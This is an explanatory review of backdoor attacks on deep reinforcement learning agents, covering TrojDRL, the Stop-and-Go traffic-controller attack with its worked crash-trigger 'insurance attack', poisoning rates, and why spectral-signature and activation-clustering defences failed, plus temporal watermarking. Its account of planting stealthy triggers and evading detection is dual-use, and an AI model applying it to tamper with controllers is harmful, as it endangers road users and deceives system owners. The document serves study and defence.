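# Backdoors in deep reinforcement learning and the work of Tianwei Zhang's group

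## What a backdoor in a learned agent is, and who has studied it

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model works normally until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the standard example in 2017, a traffic-sign classifier that read signs correctly except that it classified stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs.

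Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) agents can carry backdoors too. A DRL agent is a neural network that has learned, by trial and reward, to choose one action after another in a changing situation. A team at New York University planted backdoors in a DRL controller for road traffic. Tianwei Zhang's group at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore has studied how to mislead, copy and watermark DRL agents.

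### States, actions, rewards and policies

In a simple driving task, one car follows another down a single lane. Several times a second, the following car's controller reads that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. These three numbers are the state. The controller then picks an action, here how hard to accelerate or brake. The environment (usually a simulator) returns a new state and a reward, a number that is higher when traffic moves more smoothly.

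The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In DRL the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to raise the return, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ is at most 1, and any value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) set up their traffic controller this way, with vehicle positions and speeds as the state and accelerations and lane changes as the actions.

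Now suppose someone has tampered with the training. The car keeps a sensible gap on every drive its owner tries, but it accelerates when the car ahead is 6.1 metres away and moving at 4.2 metres per second. That combination of speed and distance is the trigger, and an owner who doesn't know about it could drive for a long time without encountering it.

### The definition, and two numbers to judge it by

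Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, define a backdoored policy by comparing three policies. Call them C, the clean policy that honest training would have produced; T, the target policy that the attacker wants; and B, the backdoored one. If x is an ordinary state and f(x) is the same state with the trigger added, then

B(x) ≈ C(x) and B(f(x)) ≈ T(f(x)).

This definition compares actions, whereas *TrojDRL*, an attack tool that Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues presented in 2020, compares expected returns. J(P, E) is the expected return of policy P in environment E, and E′ is the same environment with the trigger in it. The attacker wants to keep J(B, E) within a small tolerance of J(C, E) and make the loss J(C, E′) − J(B, E′) as large as possible.

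A backdoored agent can earn the same return as a clean one while acting differently. A backdoored car, for example, might brake slightly earlier on every approach. Yu and colleagues build a defence on this kind of difference.

Judging a backdoor requires both the return the agent keeps when the trigger is absent and the attack success rate, which is how often the agent does what the attacker chose when the trigger is present. Using only one of these measures can be very misleading. *SleeperNets* (2024) introduced a later attack and compared it with BadRL-M on a simulated motorway-merging task. The BadRL-M agent kept slightly more of the return, but its attack success rate was 0.2%, against 100% for the new attack, so it was effectively a clean agent.

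### Why sequence matters

A driving agent's mistake affects every state that follows, unlike a classifier's mistake on one picture, which doesn't affect the next. If the agent brakes for no reason, the next state has a lower speed, a wider gap in front and a closer car behind. Yu and colleagues say this makes backdoors in DRL especially dangerous, because small shifts in behaviour can grow into catastrophic outcomes.

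Triggers can also be spread over time. Yu and colleagues call a trigger instant if it fits into one time step and sequential if it takes several. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes a sequential attack, BackdooRL, in which two agents compete and a particular series of moves by the opponent sets off the victim's backdoor. The opponent doesn't have to tamper with anything at that point, because its moves are the trigger. On a road, the equivalent would be a car in front that slows, speeds up and slows again, with each manoeuvre unremarkable by itself.

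The effect can also outlast the trigger. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a grid full of holes while seeing only the 3×3 block of squares around it. The agent used an LSTM, a network with an internal memory that carries information from step to step. In some training runs, a coloured patch appeared at a random moment, and from then on the rewards favoured the attacker's destination over the user's.

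After training, the agent needed to see the patch only once to head for the attacker's destination. In one demonstration, the patch appeared at step 12 and then disappeared, and the agent still walked to the attacker's corner. On 15×15 grids with 15 holes, the agent reached the user's destination in 95.9% of runs without the patch, compared with 98.6% for a clean agent. With the patch, it reached the attacker's destination in 97.6% of runs. When Yang and colleagues altered certain memory cells by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided holes. The network seems to have stored the goal in a few cells, separately from the skill of getting there.

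### Backdoors and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change made at run time to the input of an unaltered model to cause a wrong action. The attacker searches for an input that the model handles badly. From the outside, the result can look just like a backdoor, because in both cases a small change to the input leads to a bad action.

Wang and colleagues list three differences between backdoors and adversarial examples. A backdoor is in the model itself, it stays dormant until its trigger appears, and the attacker can design the trigger fairly freely, without fitting it to a particular dataset. The second difference is weaker than it seems, since a clean network also behaves well until somebody perturbs its input. The main difference is whether the attacker created the weakness or found it.

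Kiourti and colleagues test for this by adding a third condition to the two above, which requires J(C, E) and J(C, E′) to be nearly equal. The trigger should therefore have little effect on a clean policy. If a clean agent also fails when shown the trigger, the attacker has exploited a sensitivity that was already there.

One of Yang and colleagues' results shows how unclear the distinction can be. On a 23×23 grid with no holes and no patch, their backdoored agent should have gone to the user's destination, but it went to the attacker's in all 1,000 trials. With no holes to shuffle, the trials were identical, so this is really one case. A clean agent on the same grid went to the user's destination. Somewhere between steps 23 and 30, an ordinary sequence of observations had pushed the memory cells that held the backdoored agent's goal out of their normal range.

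Yang and colleagues call this an unintentional trigger and suggest that it could also count as a kind of adversarial example. Both labels fit, since the clean agent was unaffected and the weakness therefore came from the backdoor. But the attacker didn't choose this input, and anyone who came across it could use it, as with an adversarial perturbation.

Something similar happens in image classifiers. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that adversarial perturbations against a backdoored classifier tend to push images into the class the attacker chose for the backdoor, whereas those against a clean classifier push images into the other classes almost evenly. A search for ordinary adversarial perturbations in a backdoored model may well find the backdoor.

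### TrojDRL, the early landmark

Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents that play Atari video games. Their trigger was a 3×3 grey square in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing relevant to the game happens.

The agents learned by an actor-critic method, which uses two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. Training adjusts the probability of an action according to its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s.

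The attack has to account for that subtraction. The attacker adds the square to some of the training states and sets the reward to the maximum of +1 when the agent takes the target action. If the attacker did only that, the critic would learn to predict a reward whenever the square appears, V would rise along with Q, and the target action would gain little advantage. So the attacker also sets the reward to −1 when the agent takes any other action in those states. On Breakout, the attack failed with the +1 reward alone and succeeded with both rewards.

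TrojDRL covers two kinds of attacker. A strong attacker controls the training process, as a rented cloud service might, and can change states, actions and rewards. A weak attacker can change only the states and rewards that the environment sends to the agent, for instance by hacking the simulator. The weak attacker has to wait until the agent picks an action in a state containing the square, and then set the reward to match that action. Neither attacker can change the design of the networks or the learning algorithm.

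The attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack makes the agent take one chosen action whenever the trigger is present. An untargeted attack only has to make the agent play badly. The attacker rewards random actions when the trigger is present, so the agent learns to act almost at random whenever it sees the trigger.

The attacks required poisoning, or tampering with, only a tiny fraction of the training data. Targeted attacks needed 20,000 altered states out of 80 million, or 0.025%, while untargeted ones needed between 80,000 and 320,000, depending on the game. Timing also mattered. On Breakout, 20,000 altered states planted the backdoor when they were spaced evenly through training, but not when they were concentrated at the beginning, middle or end. With a million altered states, the agent failed to learn the game at all.

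In all five games, the targeted agents took the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time when the square was on screen. Kiourti and colleagues also measured how many consecutive states the square had to stay on screen before the agent lost a life, and the table gives the means.

| Game | Strong, targeted | Weak, targeted | Untargeted | Clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 | 27 | 32 | 822 |
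| Qbert | 34 | 35 | 68 | 570 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 40 | 124 | 274 |
| Space Invaders | 75 | 140 | 102 | 221 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 | 483 | 446 | 664 |

On Breakout, twenty-odd states is roughly the time between one hit of the ball and the next, so the backdoored agent misses the next ball. The weak attacker did nearly as well as the strong one in most of the games, so people who train on their own trusted machines are still at risk if they use somebody else's simulator. On Crazy Climber, the trigger froze the backdoored agents, which scored no points in that time, while the clean agent gained 13,870 on average. The attack therefore worked there, even though the gap is small next to the spread between runs.

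Yang and colleagues posted their grid-world agent in late February 2019, a few days before the first version of TrojDRL appeared, although Yu and colleagues credit TrojDRL as the first backdoor attack on DRL agents. Kiourti and colleagues claim only that TrojDRL was the first backdoor in a state-of-the-art DRL algorithm that did not reduce performance in clean play. They contrast it with the unintentional triggers in the earlier work.

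Among later attacks, *SleeperNets* cut the poisoning rate on Breakout to 0.001%, and *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrated a backdoor on a real wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3.

### Who did what

*Stop-and-Go* extended research on backdoors from video games to traffic. Its authors, who do not include Tianwei Zhang, are Yue Wang, Esha Sarkar, Wenqing Li, Michail Maniatakos and Saif Eddin Jabari, all from New York University's engineering school in Brooklyn or its Abu Dhabi campus.

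Zhang is an associate professor and Provost's Chair in Computing at NTU's College of Computing and Data Science, and deputy director of the university's Cyber Security Research Centre. Zhang's stated interest is building "trustworthy, efficient and intelligent systems".

The computer science bibliography dblp lists Zhang as *Tianwei Zhang 0004* because several researchers share the name. As of 17 January 2026, it listed 67 journal articles and 141 conference papers under that entry, on subjects from cryptography to the scheduling of computing clusters. Three of the conference papers concern the security of DRL agents. One, from 2020, covers adversarial perturbations. Another, from 2021, covers model extraction, which means building a copy of an agent by watching it act. The third, also from 2021, covers watermarks, which are planted responses that let an owner prove that a model is theirs.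 Other publications use reinforcement learning for engineering tasks, such as making four-legged robots walk.

Backdoors appear repeatedly in Zhang's dblp record, but in other kinds of model, such as language models, image generators and lane-detection systems for cars. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adapted four existing defences against adversarial perturbations to detect backdoor triggers in neural networks. The adapted defences detected triggers more accurately than they detected perturbations. The record lists no paper by Zhang on planting a training-time backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, and it does not include *Stop-and-Go*.

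*SSD* (Zhaoxuan Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang co-authored, describes a "state-based" backdoor attack on drones. The attack borrows the idea of a dormant trigger from machine learning, but it involves no learned policy and no poisoned training. The state is the drone's motion. When the drone manoeuvres, the attacker feeds it false satellite positions, which cause errors in the Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining sensor readings into an estimate of position.

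## The Stop-and-Go study of learned traffic control

### Traffic waves and the car that damps them

On a busy road, traffic can slow to a halt and start again without an accident, junction or roadworks causing it. One driver brakes a little, and the driver behind brakes slightly harder. Above a certain density of cars, this disturbance grows as it travels backwards along the road, forming a stop-and-go wave.

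In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) produced stop-and-go waves with real cars. They put 21 or 22 cars on a flat circular track 260 metres around and told the drivers to follow the car in front and close any gaps. Waves appeared in every experiment. Then one car began holding close to the traffic's average speed, and the waves died away. Fuel use fell by up to 40%, and traffic flow rose by up to 15%. That car used formulas engineers had written by hand, except in one experiment, where a trained human driver controlled its speed.

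Wang and colleagues used a DRL controller for this task and then planted a backdoor in it. They worked entirely in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a program that simulates traffic vehicle by vehicle. Their main circuit is a single 230-metre lane with 21 vehicles. One is automated, and the rest follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how people adjust their speed to the car in front. A second circuit has two lanes of the same length, with 21 vehicles in each lane and again one automated car.

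On the single lane, the automated car observes only itself and the car in front. The training algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for actions that can take any value in a range. The actor, C, takes a state s and returns one acceleration, C(s). The critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from an action, instead of V(s). An accurate critic satisfies

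Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, C(s′))],

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Training pushes the critic towards this equality and adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises Q. Both networks are small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

The reward at each step is the sum of two scores between 0 and 1:

r = [1 − D/v]⁺ + [1 − K/k]⁺.

Here v is the desired speed, D is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the vehicles' speeds and v, K is the typical change in their speeds since the last step, and k is the largest change they can make. The plus sign means that a negative score counts as zero. Both scores cover every vehicle on the circuit, so the automated car scores higher when it makes the other vehicles' driving smoother.

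The clean controller took over after 100 seconds, once waves had formed. About 50 seconds later, all the cars were moving at roughly 3.8 metres per second with about 5 metres between them. On the two-lane circuit, the automated car also learned to switch lanes rapidly, so the drivers around it did not have to brake sharply.

### Who plants the backdoor and who sets it off

The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker retrains the controller. A company hired to train the controller could do this, and so could anyone able to replace the model before it goes into the car.

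In the second stage, somebody drives the car in front of the automated one. This driver needs no access to the automated car's computer or sensors, because slowing to a particular speed at the right moment is enough to put the automated car in the trigger state. The sensor readings are all correct, so a defence that looks for faked sensor data would not detect the attack.

TrojDRL planted its backdoor through the rewards, whereas Wang and colleagues used imitation learning. They recorded states together with the clean controller's action in each, added trigger states paired with the accelerations the attacker wanted, and retrained the network on the mixture. The final version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in September 2021, used 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples. The first version, titled *Watch your back* and dated 2020, used 8,000 and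 160.

The backdoor succeeds if the retrained controller, B, meets two conditions. Let R be the set of trigger states and T(s) the acceleration the attacker wants in state s. Then

B(s) ≈ C(s) for genuine states outside R, and B(s) ≈ T(s) for states in R.

These match the general definition of a backdoored policy, except that the trigger is an ordinary traffic state rather than something added to the state.

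### Choosing a trigger

A traffic trigger is useful only if a driver can bring it about, whereas a trigger for an image classifier can use pixels of any colour. In the first version of the study, both speeds had to be between 0 and 10 metres per second, and the gap had to be under 120 metres because the 22 cars, each 5 metres long, take up 110 of the circuit's 230 metres. These limits still allow around 12 million combinations in steps of about 0.1. For the final version, Wang and colleagues estimated from simulated traffic how quantities such as the maximum speed and the minimum spacing vary, and drew their triggers from within those tighter ranges.

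The attacker's action must also be harmful in the trigger state. Hard braking starts a wave only if the car is moving fairly fast, so the triggers meant to cause congestion have the automated car travelling at around 4 metres per second, close to its normal speed.

Among the states that pass both tests, the attacker prefers those closest to genuine data, because a defender who inspects the training set will look for outliers. The final version measures closeness by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre of the data after allowing for how widely each quantity varies and how the quantities move together. For a state x, with the data's mean m and covariance matrix Σ, it is

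√((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)).

Wang and colleagues accepted a trigger if it lay within the distance that covers 99% of the genuine samples. For the congestion attack, that limit was 26.98, and the centre of the trigger set was at a distance of 15.48. For their other attack, a deliberate crash, the centre was at 8.8. A trigger that passes this test is not among the most extreme 1% of states, but it could still be fairly unusual.

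The more closely a trigger resembles normal traffic, the more likely normal traffic is to set it off by accident. This is a risk for the attacker, because a controller that brakes or crashes for no reason will attract attention.

The trigger has to be a region of states, since no driver can hit an exact speed and gap. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker needs relatively few samples to describe this region, however complex the traffic system is. If a physical quantity has a range of width w, they show that its distribution can be estimated to within an error ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, from

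N ≥ max{(4√π · w/ε)⁵, (2w²/ε²) ln(1/δ)}

samples. Nothing in this formula depends on the size of the network or the number of vehicles. But the bound is very loose. Even if ε is as large as w, which would make the estimate worthless, the first term calls for about 17,900 samples, and the experiments used 800. The formula supports the claim that complexity doesn't matter, while the evidence that 800 samples are enough comes from the experiments. It also covers only the description of the region, and leaves open how easily a network can learn it.

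### One trigger worked through

The crash is an "insurance attack". In many countries, the law blames the driver behind for a rear-end collision, so a dishonest driver could make an automated car run into them and then claim compensation.

The trigger for this attack on the single lane centres on a state in which the automated car is moving at 4.02 metres per second, the car in front at 1.99, and the gap is 2.36 metres. In the next second, the automated car covers 4.02 + a/2 metres if it accelerates at a, and the car in front covers 1.99. They collide if the automated car makes up the whole gap:

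4.02 + a/2 ≥ 1.99 + 2.36, which gives a ≥ 0.66.

The attacker chooses exactly this acceleration, 0.66 metres per second squared. The clean controller C brakes in this state, returning a negative number, so the backdoor meets its second condition if B returns about 0.66.

In one state from settled traffic, by contrast, both cars travel at 3.8 metres per second and are 5 metres apart. The same calculation gives a ≥ 10, more than three times the limit of 3 metres per second squared that the first version set for its vehicles. So no action could cause a crash within a second, and the first condition requires B to behave just as C does.

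The trigger state is already dangerous. The gap is closing at about 2 metres per second, so the cars would collide in 1.2 seconds even if the automated car kept its speed. The driver in front creates most of the danger, and the backdoor mainly stops the automated car from braking.

### What the attacks did

Wang and colleagues ran each attack on both controllers. The table gives the state in which the backdoor activated and what each controller did. Speeds are in m/s, gaps in m and accelerations in m/s². Negative accelerations indicate braking.

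| Attack | Automated car's speed | Front car's speed | Gap | Clean controller | Backdoored controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion, one lane | 3.99 | 3.64 | 13.45 | 0.18 | −2.1 |
| Insurance, one lane | 3.99 | 2.23 | 2.17 | −2.98 | 0.78 |
| Insurance, two lanes | 3.80 | 1.81 | 2.08 | −0.98 | 0.09 |

In the congestion attack, the driver in front slowed down slightly at 155 seconds, which would not have looked unusual. The clean controller, with more than 13 metres of clear road ahead, would have sped up a little. The backdoored controller braked hard and began to accelerate again five seconds later. By about 180 seconds, stop-and-go waves had returned and some cars had come to a complete stop. The same manoeuvre caused no congestion with the clean controller.

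In the insurance attack on one lane, the driver in front slowed to about 2.2 metres per second for one second, starting at 308 seconds. The automated car accelerated and hit the car in front at 309 seconds, and traffic on the whole circuit stopped behind them. Wang and colleagues repeated this attack with 20 random starting traffic arrangements, and it succeeded every time. Twenty runs is a small sample, and an attack with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all 20 about one time in twenty.

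They also checked whether the controller was vulnerable only because it had overfitted its training data. They trained another controller with a penalty on large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, and planted the backdoor again. The new controller performed just as well in normal traffic and crashed in the same way.

On the two-lane circuit, the controller accelerated at only 0.09, although the trigger set centres on 0.69. The state was also some way from the centre of the set, where the automated car travels at 4.49 metres per second. The cars still crashed because they were so close that failing to brake was enough to cause a collision. The crash blocked one lane and sent stop-and-go waves through the other. Wang and colleagues report no congestion attack on this circuit.

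The clean controllers avoided the crash in both insurance tests. The attacks are therefore true backdoors by the standard of Kiourti and colleagues, who say a trigger should have little effect on a clean agent.

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller performed almost as well as the clean one. In three runs, Wang and colleagues switched the controller on at 100, 150 or 200 seconds and left it on for 400 seconds. Its average total reward was 468.198, compared with 469.210 for the clean controller, a loss of 0.2%. The largest loss they report in any test is 1%. An owner who judged the controller by its reward would have no reason to suspect it. However, the three runs total only 20 minutes of simulated driving, which is too little to show how often ordinary traffic would set off the trigger by chance.

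### Two attempts to detect the triggers

Wang and colleagues then tested two defenses from 2018 that search a training set for poisoned samples. Both examine a network's internal activity, on the theory that poisoned samples stand out there even if they look normal.

The first, spectral signatures, comes from Tran, Li and Mądry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the list of numbers that represents each example in one of the later layers. For each class, the defender subtracts the average list and finds the single direction in which the lists vary most. An example's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network.

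On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. In most of the experiments, removing the high-scoring images brought the error rate on images with the trigger to within 1% of a clean network's.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the averages of the poisoned and clean groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The required distance grows as the poisoned share falls, from about 11 standard deviations at 5% to more than 24 at the 1% share in the traffic study. The method can still work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

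A traffic controller does not sort its inputs into classes, so Wang and colleagues divided their samples into those where the car accelerates and those where it brakes. In both single-lane attacks, the trigger samples' scores fell within the range of the genuine samples' scores. A defender who removed the highest-scoring samples would have discarded genuine data and kept the triggers.

The second method is activation clustering, which Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The defender records the last hidden layer's activity for every example in a class, compresses each record to a few numbers, and uses an algorithm to sort the examples into two clusters. In a poisoned class, one cluster should hold the clean examples and the other the poisoned ones. The method separated the two almost perfectly on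 handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews.

The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender has to decide whether the split is a sign of poisoning. One guide is the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when each example is much closer to its own cluster than to the other. Chen and colleagues found scores of 0.11 or less for clean classes and suggested treating scores above a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 as suspicious. If trusted clean data are available, they recommend comparing against the score for those data instead.

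For the traffic controller, the score was 0.74 with genuine data and 0.75 with poisoned data. Wang and colleagues conclude that activation clustering cannot detect their triggers. Their plots support this because the clusters do not match the actual split between trigger and genuine samples.

The scores are weaker evidence. Clean data scored 0.74, enough to be flagged as poisoned under the suggested threshold, so the controller's activity falls into two distinct groups even without poisoning. The score is also an average over all samples, so the 1% that were poisoned could hardly have changed it, however unusual they were. The lowest share of poisoned data in the 2018 experiments was 10%. The method may therefore have failed partly because it suits classifiers better than controllers, not only because the triggers were well hidden.

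Similar failures occur with images. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering separates poisoned from clean data poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues designed poisoned images whose representations inside the network resemble those of clean images.

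### How far the results reach

The study ran entirely in a simulator, on a circuit with no junctions, pedestrians or hills. Real sensors make errors, and real drivers behave less regularly than a formula. Either could make the trigger harder to produce on purpose or easier to produce by accident. The gap in the insurance attack was about 2 metres, so a measurement error of half a metre would matter.

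Learned traffic controllers have since been tested on real roads. In November 2022, Jang, Lichtle and colleagues ran them on 100 vehicles on the I-24 highway in Nashville, the largest field test of its kind according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024). The test did not involve backdoors, but it makes the scenario less hypothetical than it was in 2020.

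Wang and colleagues also studied only one automated car at a time. If many cars ran copies of the same backdoored controller, one car's sudden braking might put the next into its own trigger state and spread the disturbance. Or the other cars might keep driving normally and absorb it, as a single automated car does with ordinary traffic waves. The experiments don't show which would happen.

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker can retrain the model. A manufacturer that trains its own controllers and guards them carefully would be much harder to attack in this way. Later work also uses driving behaviour as a trigger. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes such an attack on learned traffic lights. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025)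 describes one in which the attacker poisons only the data and does not need to control the training, though still in simulation.

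## What Zhang's group found about deep reinforcement learning agents

Zhang's group studied hidden behaviour in DRL agents from the owner's perspective. Training a good agent is expensive, and a company may later need to prove that a competitor's agent is a stolen copy. *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a watermark for this purpose. Kangjie Chen is the first author, and Zhang is one of the five authors, all at NTU.

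Owners of image classifiers often use a backdoor as a watermark. They train the classifier to give odd answers to a secret set of pictures, and later send those pictures to a suspect model. If it gives the same odd answers, it is probably a copy. A wrong answer about a secret picture does no harm, but an agent's mistake affects what happens to it next, so Chen and colleagues argue that such a watermark could make an agent crash or fail, which is unacceptable in something like a self-driving car.

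In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sun, Zhang and colleagues had already shown that a few adversarial perturbations can be enough to disrupt a clean agent. They designed two attacks to use as few as possible. In the first, the attacker predicts the coming states and actions, estimates the damage from each possible disturbance, and picks the most damaging one. This attack needed to disturb only one time step in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and two in the video games Pong and Breakout. In the second, a trained model chooses when to disturb the agent, and it needed fewer than five steps in four simulated robot-control tasks. Some moments are clearly critical, so a watermark has to avoid them.

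### A mark in states the agent never visits

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had avoided the danger by putting their watermark outside the task. They used Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it and earns one point per step. The simulator limits the cart's position to between −4.8 and 4.8 and the pole's angle to within 24 degrees. They invented four states beyond both limits, with positions of ±5 and angles of ±25 degrees, and joined them in a loop. In each state, one push earns a point and leads to the next state, while the other loses a point and ends the episode.

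Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q(s, a) for every action and takes the action with the highest value. It trained on one episode of the loop after every ten episodes of the ordinary game. After training, it scored the maximum of 500 on both the game and the loop. Three unmarked agents also scored 500 in the ordinary game, but averaged between 1.4 and 2.8 on the loop.

The agent chooses between two pushes only four times in the loop. If an unrelated DQN chose at random in these unfamiliar states, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right and scoring 500. A more complex loop would reduce that chance but take more training. Chen and colleagues object that a thief who sees a cart in an impossible position knows that somebody is looking for a watermark, and can falsify the answers. They wanted a watermark made only of states from normal play, which brings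 back the risk of damage.

### Where another action does no harm

Their solution is to mark only damage-free states, in which the agent can take any action other than its favourite and still complete its task well. The formal definition has two conditions:

1. The variance of the agent's action probabilities is below a limit ε.
2. If the agent takes any action other than its favourite, it still finishes the episode with a score of at least ψ.

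Suppose an agent has four actions, with probabilities (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) in one state and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) in another. The variances are 0.0005 and 0.173, so a limit of 0.15 would allow the first state and exclude the second. The agent's strong preference in the second state may mean that the other actions lead to a crash. The nearly equal probabilities in the first state show only that the agent has no strong preference there. It may have rarely met this state in training and never learned that the fourth action drives it into a wall. Low variance alone therefore doesn't make a state damage-free, and the owner has to check the second condition as well.

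Starting from a random state, the owner checks by brute force, trying each alternative action and playing out the rest of the episode. If the worst score is high enough and the variance is low enough, the owner adds the state to the sequence and moves on to the next state. If any state fails, the owner discards the whole sequence.

For Cart-Pole, Chen and colleagues set the variance limit at 0.15 and the minimum score at 195 out of 200. With only two actions, this limit admits any state in which the preferred action has a probability below about 89%, so the score mainly determines which states qualify. The variance condition can't separate one state from another for a DQN, because a DQN always takes its preferred action. That action has probability 1 and the others 0, so the variance is the same in every state.

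The search also tries only one departure at a time, but several departures that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In Cart-Pole, reversing one push after another made the system so fragile that no usable sequence was left. Chen and colleagues avoided this by changing the action only in every second state.

### Paying for a different action

The owner then retrains the agent to behave differently in these states. For each one, the owner picks a random action b other than the favourite and adds a bonus η to its reward:

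r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η, if s is in the sequence and a = b;

r′(s, a) = r(s, a), otherwise.

The bonus applies in few states, but it is large. In Cart-Pole it was 10, against an ordinary reward of 1 per step, and Chen and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 times the ordinary reward. The agent doesn't have to take action b every time, since a clear shift in its action probabilities is enough.

Retraining stops once the agent's score passes a set threshold. The owner then runs the agent from the first state of each sequence and records, as the watermark, the states it passes through and its new action probabilities.

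### Reading the mark back

To test a suspect agent, the owner puts it in the first watermark state, collects 10,000 actions and works out how often each one occurs. The owner then compares these frequencies, q, with the recorded probabilities, p, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

d = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), summed over all actions a.

The distance is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the recorded probabilities of pushing left and right in one state are 0.3 and 0.7. A suspect with 0.32 and 0.68 is at a distance of about 0.001, while one with 0.8 and 0.2 is at 0.58. The owner adds up the distances along each sequence, averages the totals, and declares a match if the average is 0.5 or less. A suspect that can't reach the next state in the sequence counts as unrelated.

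The owner needs to see only the suspect agent's actions, not its network. But the owner must also put the agent in exactly the same state thousands of times, which is easy in a simulator and very hard with someone else's robot or car.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Cart-Pole, using agents that choose actions at random according to their probabilities, and on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, using DQNs. For a DQN, the statistical test only checks whether every action matches, because one mismatch makes the distance infinite. In each task, they trained some watermarked agents from scratch and added the watermark to others by fine-tuning, which means training a finished agent further. They then tampered with the agents by fine-tuning them or compressing them from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The table shows the share of watermarked agents that the test identified.

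| | Cart-Pole, from scratch | Cart-Pole, added later | LunarLander, from scratch | LunarLander, added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 96.7% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| After fine-tuning | 95% | 83% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| After compression | 91.5% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The test also matched some unmarked agents, 4.2% or 5.8% of them in Cart-Pole and 1.6% or 2.5% in LunarLander. The Cart-Pole test included 120 unmarked agents, so five or seven were false matches, which is a high rate for a test used to accuse someone of theft.

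The watermarked agents averaged 196 to 198 points in Cart-Pole, where 195 counts as solving the task, and about 201 in LunarLander, where the threshold is 200. These averages show that a watermarked agent can solve both tasks. But because training stopped when an agent reached the required score, they don't show whether the watermark reduced performance.

The tampering was fairly mild. Fine-tuning lasted 50 episodes in Cart-Pole and 100 in LunarLander, about a tenth of the training a new LunarLander agent needs. In the same year, according to dblp, Guo, Zhang and others published *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, which describes a stronger attack for removing watermarks from neural networks. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Guo and Zhang on this subject as a reason to distrust existing watermarks, but they didn't try such an attack on their own watermark.

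*FLARE* (2023) argues more broadly that watermarks fail against well-informed attackers. It proposes fingerprinting instead, which doesn't change the agent's training and identifies the agent by its response to specially made adversarial perturbations. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) still uses the earlier idea of hiding ownership signals in an agent's choices among options that do the same job.

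### Whether the watermark is itself a backdoor

Judging by how it works, the temporal watermark is a backdoor. The owner ties behaviour that users don't know about to a particular sequence of states, and plants it by raising the reward for a chosen action, much as Kiourti and colleagues did in TrojDRL. In other states, the agent is meant to act as before. This fits the definition that Yu and colleagues give, with the owner in the attacker's place. The watermark still fits even though it uses ordinary states, since the triggers in *Stop-and-Go* are ordinary traffic states too. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) divides existing watermarks into backdoor-based and output-side ones. The temporal watermark seems to belong in the first group, because it is built into the policy and responds to particular states.

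The argument against calling the watermark a backdoor is that it should do little harm and that the agent's owner consents to it, since the owner plants it. In the definition that Kiourti and colleagues use, the attacker wants the trigger to reduce the agent's return as much as possible, whereas Chen and colleagues choose states in which the loss should be close to zero. If the agent reaches those states in normal use, it may take an unusual action, but its performance on the task shouldn't suffer.

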